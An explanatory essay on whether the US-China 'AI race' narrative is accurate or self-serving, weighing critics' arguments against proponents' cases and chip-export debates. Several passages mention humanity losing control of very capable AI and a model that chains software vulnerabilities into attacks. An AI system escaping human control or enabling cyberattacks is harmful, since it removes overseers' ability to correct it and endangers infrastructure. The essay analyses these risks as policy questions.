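# Is the "AI race" story self-serving? The critics' arguments and the replies

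## What is the "AI race" narrative, and who criticises it?

The AI race narrative is the claim that countries, chiefly the United States and China, are in a contest over artificial intelligence that one of them will win. American officials, executives and journalists have described AI this way since about 2017, and the narrative is now US government policy. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* notes that the government's AI plan, released on 23 July 2025, is titled "Winning the AI Race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The strongest versions of the narrative concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo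 describes a view he found among Washington policymakers and think tanks, that whoever gets to something like AGI first wins because they will use the lead for strategic gain. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

Critics argue that the "AI race" story is false, that telling it does harm, and that it serves the companies that tell it. The same critic often makes all three arguments at once, and people on both sides then treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

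### Race, arms race, cold war

"Race" is the loosest of the words in use. Taken literally, it implies a shared track, a finish line and a winner, none of which is obvious in AI. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, asks how anyone would measure who is ahead, and says there are so many statistics that a skilful selection can support any story. In the slides for a 2019 talk, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, similarly lists separate competitions for research talent, industrial uses, emerging markets and military applications, with different and changing leaders.

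An arms race is a narrower idea, in which rival states build up weapons in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. Lewis traces it from the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European competitors built warships in response to each other's, through the rearmament of the 1930s and the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. In those cases an observer could count the weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) used a stricter test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable nations at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic pressures. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25 percent.

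Scharre judged that the United States and China arguably meet the test's requirement of comparable rivals, but that military AI fails its requirement on spending. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. Private investment was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons. The argument is sound but limited, because a share of one year's budget does not measure how fast spending is growing, and the figure is six years old.

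Scharre still saw competition in AI. He argued that nations may well be in a *technology* race to adopt it across their economies, and that their armed forces face a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds, and both end up less safe. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gave the standard example when he asked what a side that kept humans in charge would do if its rival handed decisions to machines that act faster, even if they decide badly. So showing that there is no AI arms race does not refute the broader claim that there is a race.

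*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) treats "AI race" and "AI competition" as milder terms than "arms race" and "cold war". It says the stronger terms present AI as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified ("securitisation"). "Cold war" also brings in military ideas, values and imagery ("militarisation") and invites people to see the present as a rerun of the contest with the Soviet Union, with its blocs and ideological stakes. Chinese officials reject the "cold war" label and accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality" over its export controls, the legal limits on selling goods such as advanced chips to certain countries.

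In practice, calling AI development a "race" often securitises it even without any mention of arms or cold wars. The 2025 US plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote in a 2026 essay for Lawfare, uses only the word "race", but it makes "dominance" the goal and promises military as well as economic benefits to the country with the largest AI ecosystem. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race", that speed therefore wins, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned systems.

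Some writers want a better metaphor but disagree on what it should be. Verity Harding, a Cambridge-based writer on AI policy, prefers the space race, because the rivals in space also collaborated. Ulnicane objects to that comparison in *Against the new space race*, arguing that it treats technology as a zero-sum game, in which one country's gain is another's loss, and puts pressure on governments to regulate less. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, propose "geopolitical innovation race", which conveys rivalry without implying weapons. The longer study behind that article, written with Daniel Lambach and summarised in PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), describes a middle ground in which governments act on a mix of economic, security and status motives and rarely use their opportunities to cooperate.

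### From a Chinese plan to an American catchphrase

The phrase "AI arms race" is older than the rivalry between two countries that it now describes. In a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, prominent AI and robotics researchers asked whether humanity would start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They meant the phrase as a warning and did not single out any two countries.

The AI race story became one about the United States and China after 20 July 2017, when China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Within three weeks *Wired* ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race". That September Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, a line that writers on the subject have repeated ever since. In its National Security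 Strategy of the same year, the US named China a strategic competitor. The phrase "arms race" became common in headlines over the following year. The bibliography of *Mainframes*, an early study of how people talk about AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes "The New Arms Race in AI" from the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2018 and "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race" from Bloomberg that November.

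He and Heeks trace the term "AI cold war" to an October 2018 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer, who wrote that by midsummer, talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was pervasive in the American media. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it", although he wanted more money for AI. A year later, Andrew Yang said in a Democratic presidential debate that the country was potentially losing one. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, replied that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better.

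CSET's *Contending Frames* (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI: as competition between countries, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush, and as the end of work. Competition was the most common of the four. But more than 95 percent of the articles described what AI companies were doing without using any of these frames, and many were ordinary financial reporting. Thompson and Bremmer's word "pervasive" therefore fits political commentary about AI much better than it fits news about AI. On Google Scholar, He and Heeks found only 12 sources containing the harsher label "AI cold war" for 2019, and 32 for 2024.

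### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning

Much of the later criticism descends from *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a five-page critique of race talk by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018). The paper appeared before most of those headlines and is dated November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan. Stephen Cave ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there. In early 2018 the paper shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. The Partnership on AI, a body that brings together the leading AI firms, sponsored the prize, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award* notice.

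The paper distinguishes three things covered by the word "race": the rhetoric of a race, an actual race, and a race that somebody wins.

Race rhetoric carries risks even if nobody is racing. Deciding how a powerful technology should benefit people broadly takes slow deliberation among many parties, across borders, and talk of a contest between "us" and "them" makes that harder. It can also start the race it describes, since a government that hears a rival announce a race has some reason to join. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines that builds on the paper, adds that once people see research as a fierce competition, they start to see ethical considerations as impediments and remove them.

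In an actual race, a developer that expects to lose if it is late has a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and states that see each other as opponents in a decisive contest run a higher risk of conflict.

Winning the race would itself be dangerous, because it would concentrate power in whoever held the technology. This part of the argument depends on what the prize is. In slides from 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether there is room for many winners and whether one party can reach an unassailable lead. The answers are fairly reassuring for ordinary AI products, but might not be for AGI, which he describes as speculative. He adds that "beliefs matter", since people may race for an unassailable lead whether or not one exists.

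Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw a role for AI researchers in the response and sketched alternatives to the race narrative that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. The slides list more concrete possibilities: attention to rhetoric, models for sharing and openness, engagement outside the West and, in the longer term, a joint project to develop AGI or a global agreement on distributing its benefits.

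The paper is a short argument about what could happen, and it does not measure whether race talk had changed anyone's conduct. According to the paper, the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies fought over a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China announced ambitions to lead. Seven years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh was much harsher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the story of a US-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

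### What the wider literature holds

The closest thing to a survey of this literature is a review by He and Heeks. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for "AI cold war", screened the results for relevance, and excluded works about business management or other rivalries, such as Russia's with the West. That left 62 publications up to 2024. They added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, which they chose by importance because there were too many to search systematically. Theirs is a narrative review, which relies on interpretation and does not weigh studies against each other statistically. "AI cold war" is also a loaded phrase, and searching for it probably turns up more critics of the idea than searching for "AI competition" would. So although the review is a good guide to which arguments exist, it does not reliably show how many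 experts hold them.

Writers who affirm an AI cold war argue that most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses, that the technology spreads through ordinary products and is harder to contain than missiles, and that the major powers are already paying to put it into their armed forces. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in 2018 that the United States risked taking its superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy did with the aircraft carrier. Others point to the Chinese military's programme of "intelligentized warfare", or treat AI as a test of whether democracies or autocracies will shape world order. A smaller group accepts part of this case but criticises its conclusions. Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova, both critics, grant that some of the narrative's claims rest on "genuine security concerns and important unknowns".

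One of the three criticisms in the review is that the threat is exaggerated. Bryson and Malikova compared patents and the market value of firms, and found China far behind the United States. The columnist Parmy Olson counted 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China. In addition, He and Heeks cite a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI that ranks the United States first and China twenty-third. That ranking deserves little weight. Arthur Holland Michel, writing for Chatham House in 2023, complained that earlier editions of the index gave the existence of a national AI strategy the same weight as the national rate of internet use. A more general problem is that most of this evidence predates early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some leading American ones.

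Some critics try to explain the exaggeration of the threat by industry interest. They say that American technology firms invoke China to ward off regulation and, together with parts of the defence establishment, to attract public money. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, has compiled a timeline of examples. Bryson and Malikova ask whether at least some of the claims about an AI cold war could "be intended to disrupt new regulation". According to He and Heeks, some of these critics think the people making such claims believe them. They also report Jinghan Zeng's argument that China's central government, too, presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

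The last and longest group of criticisms concerns the narrative's harmful effects. As the United States and China each treat AI as a security issue, they may push each other further in that direction and make military confrontation more likely. Suspicion makes joint research harder and has frightened scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Governments give less support to non-military uses. Third countries come under pressure to choose a side, although by Bryson and Malikova's count the European Union's firms hold about as many patents as China's. The evidence for these harms varies widely. For instance, researchers have surveyed the fear among Chinese-American scientists, while the increased risk of military confrontation is a forecast.

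### Who the critics are

Critics of the narrative have different concerns. Researchers on catastrophic risk worry mainly about losing control of very capable AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose a race to AGI or beyond, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the systems it builds. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. These researchers share more assumptions with the people who want to race than other critics do. Both groups take seriously the possibility of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field) and of a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to let its holder lastingly dominate all rivals), but they draw different conclusions from it. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who has written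 on this point for years, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people may obviously be racing even though going fast is not clearly in their own selfish interest.

Critics of corporate power care more about which domestic companies receive contracts, subsidies and exemptions, and who bears the costs. This camp includes AI Now and much of the journalism on the subject, such as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That article draws on research its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the camps overlap.

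International-relations scholars and foreign-policy analysts, including Scharre, Triolo, Lewis, and Schmid and colleagues, tend to ask whether the concept fits and how it affects statecraft. Critics of the metaphor do not necessarily want less competition. Lewis, for example, dislikes "arms race" because it encourages Washington to hinder its opponent, when policies that speed up American research would serve the United States better.

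Scholars of race and empire ask why people find China in particular such a convincing villain. Kerry McInerney, for example, connects the narrative to older Western fears of Asian technological power. Others object that a story about two countries overlooks most of the world, and He and Heeks call for research on the strategies of countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

These groups of critics disagree about what is at stake. Lewis denies that advanced AI guarantees strategic advantage, which would make the race a business competition whose importance has been exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence might give one state dominance over the others, or take power away from all of them. On their view, the stakes are as high as the racers believe, and the problem is the strategy.

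### Three charges

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 passage makes every complaint in a few lines. He argues that the race is a fiction, since China does not frame its own AI development that way, and that people use the story to justify progress at all costs. He adds that many of those who promote it stand to benefit through investments, permissive rules and influence. These charges could all be correct, but each needs its own evidence, and there are historical cases in which some were true and others false.

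The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which Scharre cites as a classic arms race, was real and cost both countries a great deal for little lasting advantage. The firms that built the battleships profited from it, but each country still faced a real rival fleet. In the Cold War, by contrast, American officials based policy on a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. A false belief like this can also be fairly harmless, for example if it leads a government to fund research that was worth funding anyway.

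The claim that the race narrative is false can become outdated. A collection of essays from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge, led by Harding, questions the arms-race framing on diplomatic, civil rights, national security and economic grounds. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. If so, a story that was false in 2018 may be true by 2026 because enough people acted on it. Critics who predict this outcome should expect their claim that the race is a fiction to weaken over time, and evidence about China's intentions needs a date.

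"Self-serving" can also mean two things: that the speaker benefits from the claim, which is often easy to check, or that the speaker makes the claim *because* of the benefit, which is harder to check. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that companies selling services that benefit from the threat of conflict, and their investors, are probably motivated by profit, while the early writings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game. Neither motive settles whether the claim is true. In TIME in 2023, Grace raised a different possibility, that racing can make sense for a company or an investor but be bad for everyone else, because their incentives can differ from society's. In that case, the racers could be serving their own interests without having said anything untrue.

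The charges are still related. A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it more carefully, and if the claim fails the check, that interest helps explain why it survived so long. But the claim still has to be checked against evidence about China, the technology and what governments have done, and a list of who profits doesn't provide that evidence.

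## What is the case for racing?

Proponents of racing make at least four different arguments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is concerned with who builds superintelligence first. A congressional commission argued in 2021 that military power would depend on how quickly armed forces adopt AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wants the world to use American chips and models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants democracies to be far enough ahead that autocracies cannot set the terms. Many people combine several of these arguments, but each rests on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

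### Being first to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner published the fullest version of the winner-takes-all argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He begins by arguing that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, whoever controls it can run the equivalent of billions of them day and night, and might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A country only a year or two behind would then face weapons effectively decades ahead of its own.

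Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap means. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition did this with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, all fairly ordinary advances. The argument therefore only requires superintelligence to give one side a few decades of such progress early.

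Nuclear weapons are the obvious difficulty, since a country that can retaliate with them is hard to dominate even with far better conventional forces. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome this too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He adds that a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improves itself fast enough.

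The argument also depends on a rival that could plausibly build AGI. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as, at best, equal to those of second-tier American labs, but he expected that "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, it would build more than the United States and steal the algorithms. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought that power, more than chips, would limit the largest training clusters. He also thought security at American labs was so poor that stealing their methods would be trivial. Showing that China was not racing in 2024 therefore does not refute him, because his argument requires only that China would race once the value of AGI became obvious, and would have the means to do so.

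Aschenbrenner's remaining premise is that a dictatorship that won the race could become permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or rebel. Robots that always obey would remove this check. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to keep political systems that let people notice and correct mistakes. His argument therefore doesn't depend on American values being superior.

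Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies must get there first, and by a wide margin, because they will need some of that lead for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country with only a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so it would probably not stop. He sees the race as the way to reach a safety agreement. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for joining a non-proliferation regime.

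### Adopting AI faster than rival armed forces

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up through a 2018 defence bill, made a case for racing that does not depend on superintelligence. The commission was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and told Congress in its final report that "we must win the AI competition" (The Washington Times, 2021). It warned in the 756-page report that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if America did not act, and called for billions of dollars in investment (Marine Corps Times, *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China*, 2021).

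The military part of the argument is more about adopting AI than inventing it. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021), warns that even with the right technology, American forces would be at a disadvantage on the battlefield if they did not change how they fight to make use of it. A country that invented the best AI could therefore still lose to one that put slightly worse AI into service sooner. The commission wanted the Department of Defense to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which included giving personnel basic digital skills and access to the software they would need. But it did not want speed above all else, and the January 2021 draft of the report has chapters on the risks of AI-enabled warfare, on how to establish justified confidence in AI systems, and on privacy and civil liberties.

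This version makes the fewest assumptions about technology. It would hold even if AGI were fifty years away, because it depends only on ordinary AI being useful in war and on rivals using it. No one wins this race permanently, since an armed force that is ahead this year can still fall behind later.

The evidence for both assumptions is stronger than it was in 2021. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI and has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Its account of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, shows how a lead of a few months can matter even without superintelligence. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that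 month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the head start to get further into American infrastructure.

### Supplying the world's technology

Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, defines victory the way a technology investor might. In a June 2025 speech in Washington, covered in MeriTalk's *Sacks lays out how US can win AI race warns of repercussions*, he said the United States had to innovate faster than its competitors, build the most infrastructure, and gather the largest "ecosystem" of countries and companies around its products. If American technology made up about 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years, he said, "that means that we won".

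A month later, Sacks described defeat as a world in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, had the 80 percent. His remarks are quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*.

The reasoning is familiar from the software industry. Customers who choose a company's chips write programs for them, train their staff on them, and are then inclined to buy the next generation. The sales pay for more research. Once most of the world has adopted a standard, competitors find it very hard to displace. By this reasoning, a government that stops its own companies from selling abroad gives those customers to other suppliers and doesn't keep the technology scarce for long. Sacks complained that Washington treated diffusion as a dirty word, when it "is how technology companies win". He was criticizing the Biden administration's "diffusion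 rule", which would have restricted exports of advanced AI chips and which the Trump administration rescinded.

Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, gave the same definition in an interview that September. He said the race covers chips, models and applications, that it matters for both economic dominance and national security, and that "the metric is market share". Axios noted that this share is not simple to calculate.

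### Democracies setting the terms

Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The members would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries, and use the resulting lead in AI to gain military superiority. They would also offer AI's benefits to any country willing to support the coalition. As more countries joined, holdouts would eventually do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

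Amodei restated the proposal in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He starts from "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", an AI system that does the work of perhaps 100 million exceptionally able people. Its owner could assign the equivalent of 10 million people each to tasks such as military strategy, weapons design and intelligence analysis. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

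Amodei's argument so far resembles Aschenbrenner's, but he puts more weight on repression. Authoritarian governments have needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and argues that better AI would make such systems cheaper and more widespread. China also exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. If the countries that build the best AI also shape the rules for using it, it matters a great deal whether they are democracies.

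Amodei proposes that coalition members share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against AI-enabled attacks, and reject AI-powered repression at home. The last condition would limit what members could do with their lead. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

Like some critics of the metaphor, Anthropic doubts the race has a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over the most capable models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. The company wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It estimates that they now lead by at least several months, but says such estimates are uncertain.

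### Should the United States sell chips to China?

Because the four arguments define winning differently, they do not recommend the same policy on chips.

| Argument | What counts as winning | Selling advanced chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Reaching superintelligence first, ideally by about two years | No, because it shortens the lead |
| NSCAI | Putting AI to military use faster than rivals | The argument about adoption does not settle it |
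| Sacks and Krishnan | American technology in most of the world's AI systems | Market share favours selling, though Sacks would hold back the best chips |
| Amodei | Democracies far enough ahead to set the rules | No, and the controls should be tighter |

If a Chinese company buys a thousand American chips, that is a gain by Sacks's measure, because America's share of global computing rises and Huawei loses a customer, but a setback by Amodei's, because a rival gets the input it most lacks. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei also criticises an instinct closely related to Sacks's view, which is to treat new technologies as tools of trade policy and "diffuse our technology stack around the world". He suspects this instinct comes from experience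 with the internet and telecoms, and thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI.

Sacks says in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* that there are good arguments for not selling China leading-edge chips, but he objects to restricting sales everywhere else. Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* goes further and argues that selling Nvidia's second-, third- or fourth-best chips inside China takes business from Huawei without endangering the American lead. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about chips just below the best.

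Whether the US should sell AI chips to China depends on what China would do without them. If Huawei would fill the gap, a ban protects its home market, and sales there fund its research. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the export controls, and that Huawei will produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also argues that selling to China could hurt American market share elsewhere. If Chinese companies can meet their needs with American chips, Huawei can export the chips it would otherwise have sold them and compete for the foreign customers Sacks wants. That is a good reply as long as Huawei cannot make enough chips for both markets. If it could, Sacks's argument for selling would be much stronger.

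Washington has moved towards Sacks's position. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts and finds that they have held up better on computing and energy than on politics. According to Dubach, Aschenbrenner expected a security response, not looser export controls and commercial deals.

Some proponents combine these arguments. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agrees with Sacks that the way to lead is to distribute American systems as widely as possible, including open models that anyone can download. But he also says that export controls on chips have slowed foreign labs and should continue. He disagrees with Anthropic about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that Chinese labs break the law when they distill American models.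 Zuckerberg thinks that developers should be free to learn from anything they can observe, and that American open models cannot lead without that freedom.

### Why not stop?

All four arguments assume that if the United States slows down and China does not, China takes the lead and dangerous AI still arrives, so the United States gains little safety. This holds only if China is willing and able to continue alone, the American lead is small enough for a pause to erase it, and a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Game theorists have studied whether a race really has these payoffs, and their answers are mixed.

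Recent statements of the claim rely heavily on the lead being small. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and a policy that delayed American releases by one month could put the lead at risk. Sacks reacted similarly in July 2026 to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes posts in which he complained about bans on new data centres and a push to have federal agencies approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that the rest of the world would not play by American rules if the country bogged itself down. Six months earlier, he had also blamed the country's pessimism, as Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race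 because of pessimism* (2026) reports.

The smaller the lead, the riskier a pause becomes. Yet Aschenbrenner and Anthropic share Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that developers will cut corners on safety, and think the danger is greatest when the race is close. Both therefore want a long lead, and neither treats every safety measure as conceding the race. Amodei, for example, wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models before release and the government to be able to block those that fail. He thinks tighter chip controls would help provide time for this. Zuckerberg would rather give the government early versions of new models while training continues than have a fixed period of review. But he accepts that taking longer to deal with new risks may be safer if American labs get more than a few months ahead.

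Sacks, Zuckerberg and Amodei can therefore all say that America must not fall behind and still disagree about nearly everything a regulator might do. The claim about restraint rules out measures that would cause a longer delay than the lead allows, and the three men have different estimates of how long the delays would be and how large the lead is.

The claim is also compatible with both sides stopping together. In a June 2026 report, which Fudan University has summarised, Anthropic described how that might work. A lab that paused alone would fall behind, but a pause could work if leading labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped under the same conditions and could verify that the others had stopped.

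Aschenbrenner doubts that such a deal would last. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, under which the first country to cheat could dominate everyone else. If a few months' lead is decisive, the temptation to cheat would be enormous, and so would the fear that the other side already had. The objection is much weaker if AI gives its owner a large advantage but not a decisive one, because each side could then survive the other's cheating for a while.

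## Is there a race, and is China in it?

Every argument for racing depends on there being a rival that is also racing. Some critics reply that "race" is the wrong word for what countries do with AI, whichever countries are involved. Others accept the word but say China is pursuing something other than AGI.

### Does AI have a finish line?

Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make the fullest recent attack on the concept in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They begin with the space race, which the White House cites as its model. The race to the Moon ended when an American planted a flag there, but they argue that AI has no such endpoint. A country that builds better military AI keeps its advantage only until its rival builds something similar, and weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to make them. They conclude that a country could win permanently only by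 using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, to destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or to threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They think this is far from the natural meaning of "winning the race", and that officials who do mean it should say so.

Aschenbrenner comes close to using "race" literally. The settlement he would offer China depends on an overwhelming American lead, and his finish line is the point at which China can no longer refuse the offer.

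A contest can also matter a great deal without having a permanent winner. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, notes that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen concludes that AI is a race if it will be a weapon more important than the bomb and if the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival. If they are in a long competition for advantage, being first matters much less.

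### How long does a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson next claim that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up the rival too. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the company's first model to reason at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more computing time to think would give it new abilities. OpenAI disclosed little about how o1 worked, but competitors could see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully.

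Knowledge also spreads in more ordinary ways. Google published the design of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out what DeepSeek had done. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to speed up this spread in a real race, because a private company's data centre is an easier target than a nuclear laboratory.

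They admit that some technologies hardly spread at all. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that people learn only by doing the work. AI methods spread more easily, through papers, public access to models, and researchers who change jobs.

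This exception matters more than Arbel and Tokson allow, because AI runs on the chips that are so hard to copy. They acknowledge that the American lead before o1 rested largely on chips, data and capital, but argue that o1 shifted the contest to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. Yet labs still need chips to run their algorithms, and reasoning models need more of them because they do extra computation for every answer. Leaks also depend partly on policy. Aschenbrenner saw the same poor security and concluded that American labs should lock themselves down.

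The commercial part of the argument is that AI models have few network effects, meaning that a model does not become much more useful to each customer as more people use it. Customers can therefore switch to whatever is cheaper or more convenient. Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, gives some evidence for this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, where he reports that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. Arbel and Tokson concede that there are strong arguments on both sides. Their point applies better to models than to chips, where Sacks is right that customers find it hard to switch.

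The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is AI that improves itself. If a system could do AI research well enough to build a better system, which then built a better one, a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. They reply that a lasting lead would require exponential growth. They doubt this would happen, because most technologies run into diminishing returns and progress would eventually have to wait for hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. They also argue that rivals would catch up once the rivals' own systems began to improve themselves.

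But a lead can be decisive even if it doesn't last. Suppose that two countries' AI improves at the same rate and one country is four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.26 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, they are 16 times as capable. The follower is four months behind in either case, as Arbel and Tokson would predict, but with monthly doubling the leader has four months to use a sixteenfold advantage. The speed of improvement therefore matters more than whether the follower eventually reaches the same level. Rendall and colleagues think this kind of acceleration may already be in its early stages, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

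Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. They argue that deploying it before anyone can reliably control it would be reckless. That may well be right, but it is a reason not to race and doesn't settle whether countries are racing.

### Arms, adoption and a divided lead

Scharre's narrower objection is that American military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put that spending at roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and described an "adoption competition", in which military organisations compete to make use of the technology.

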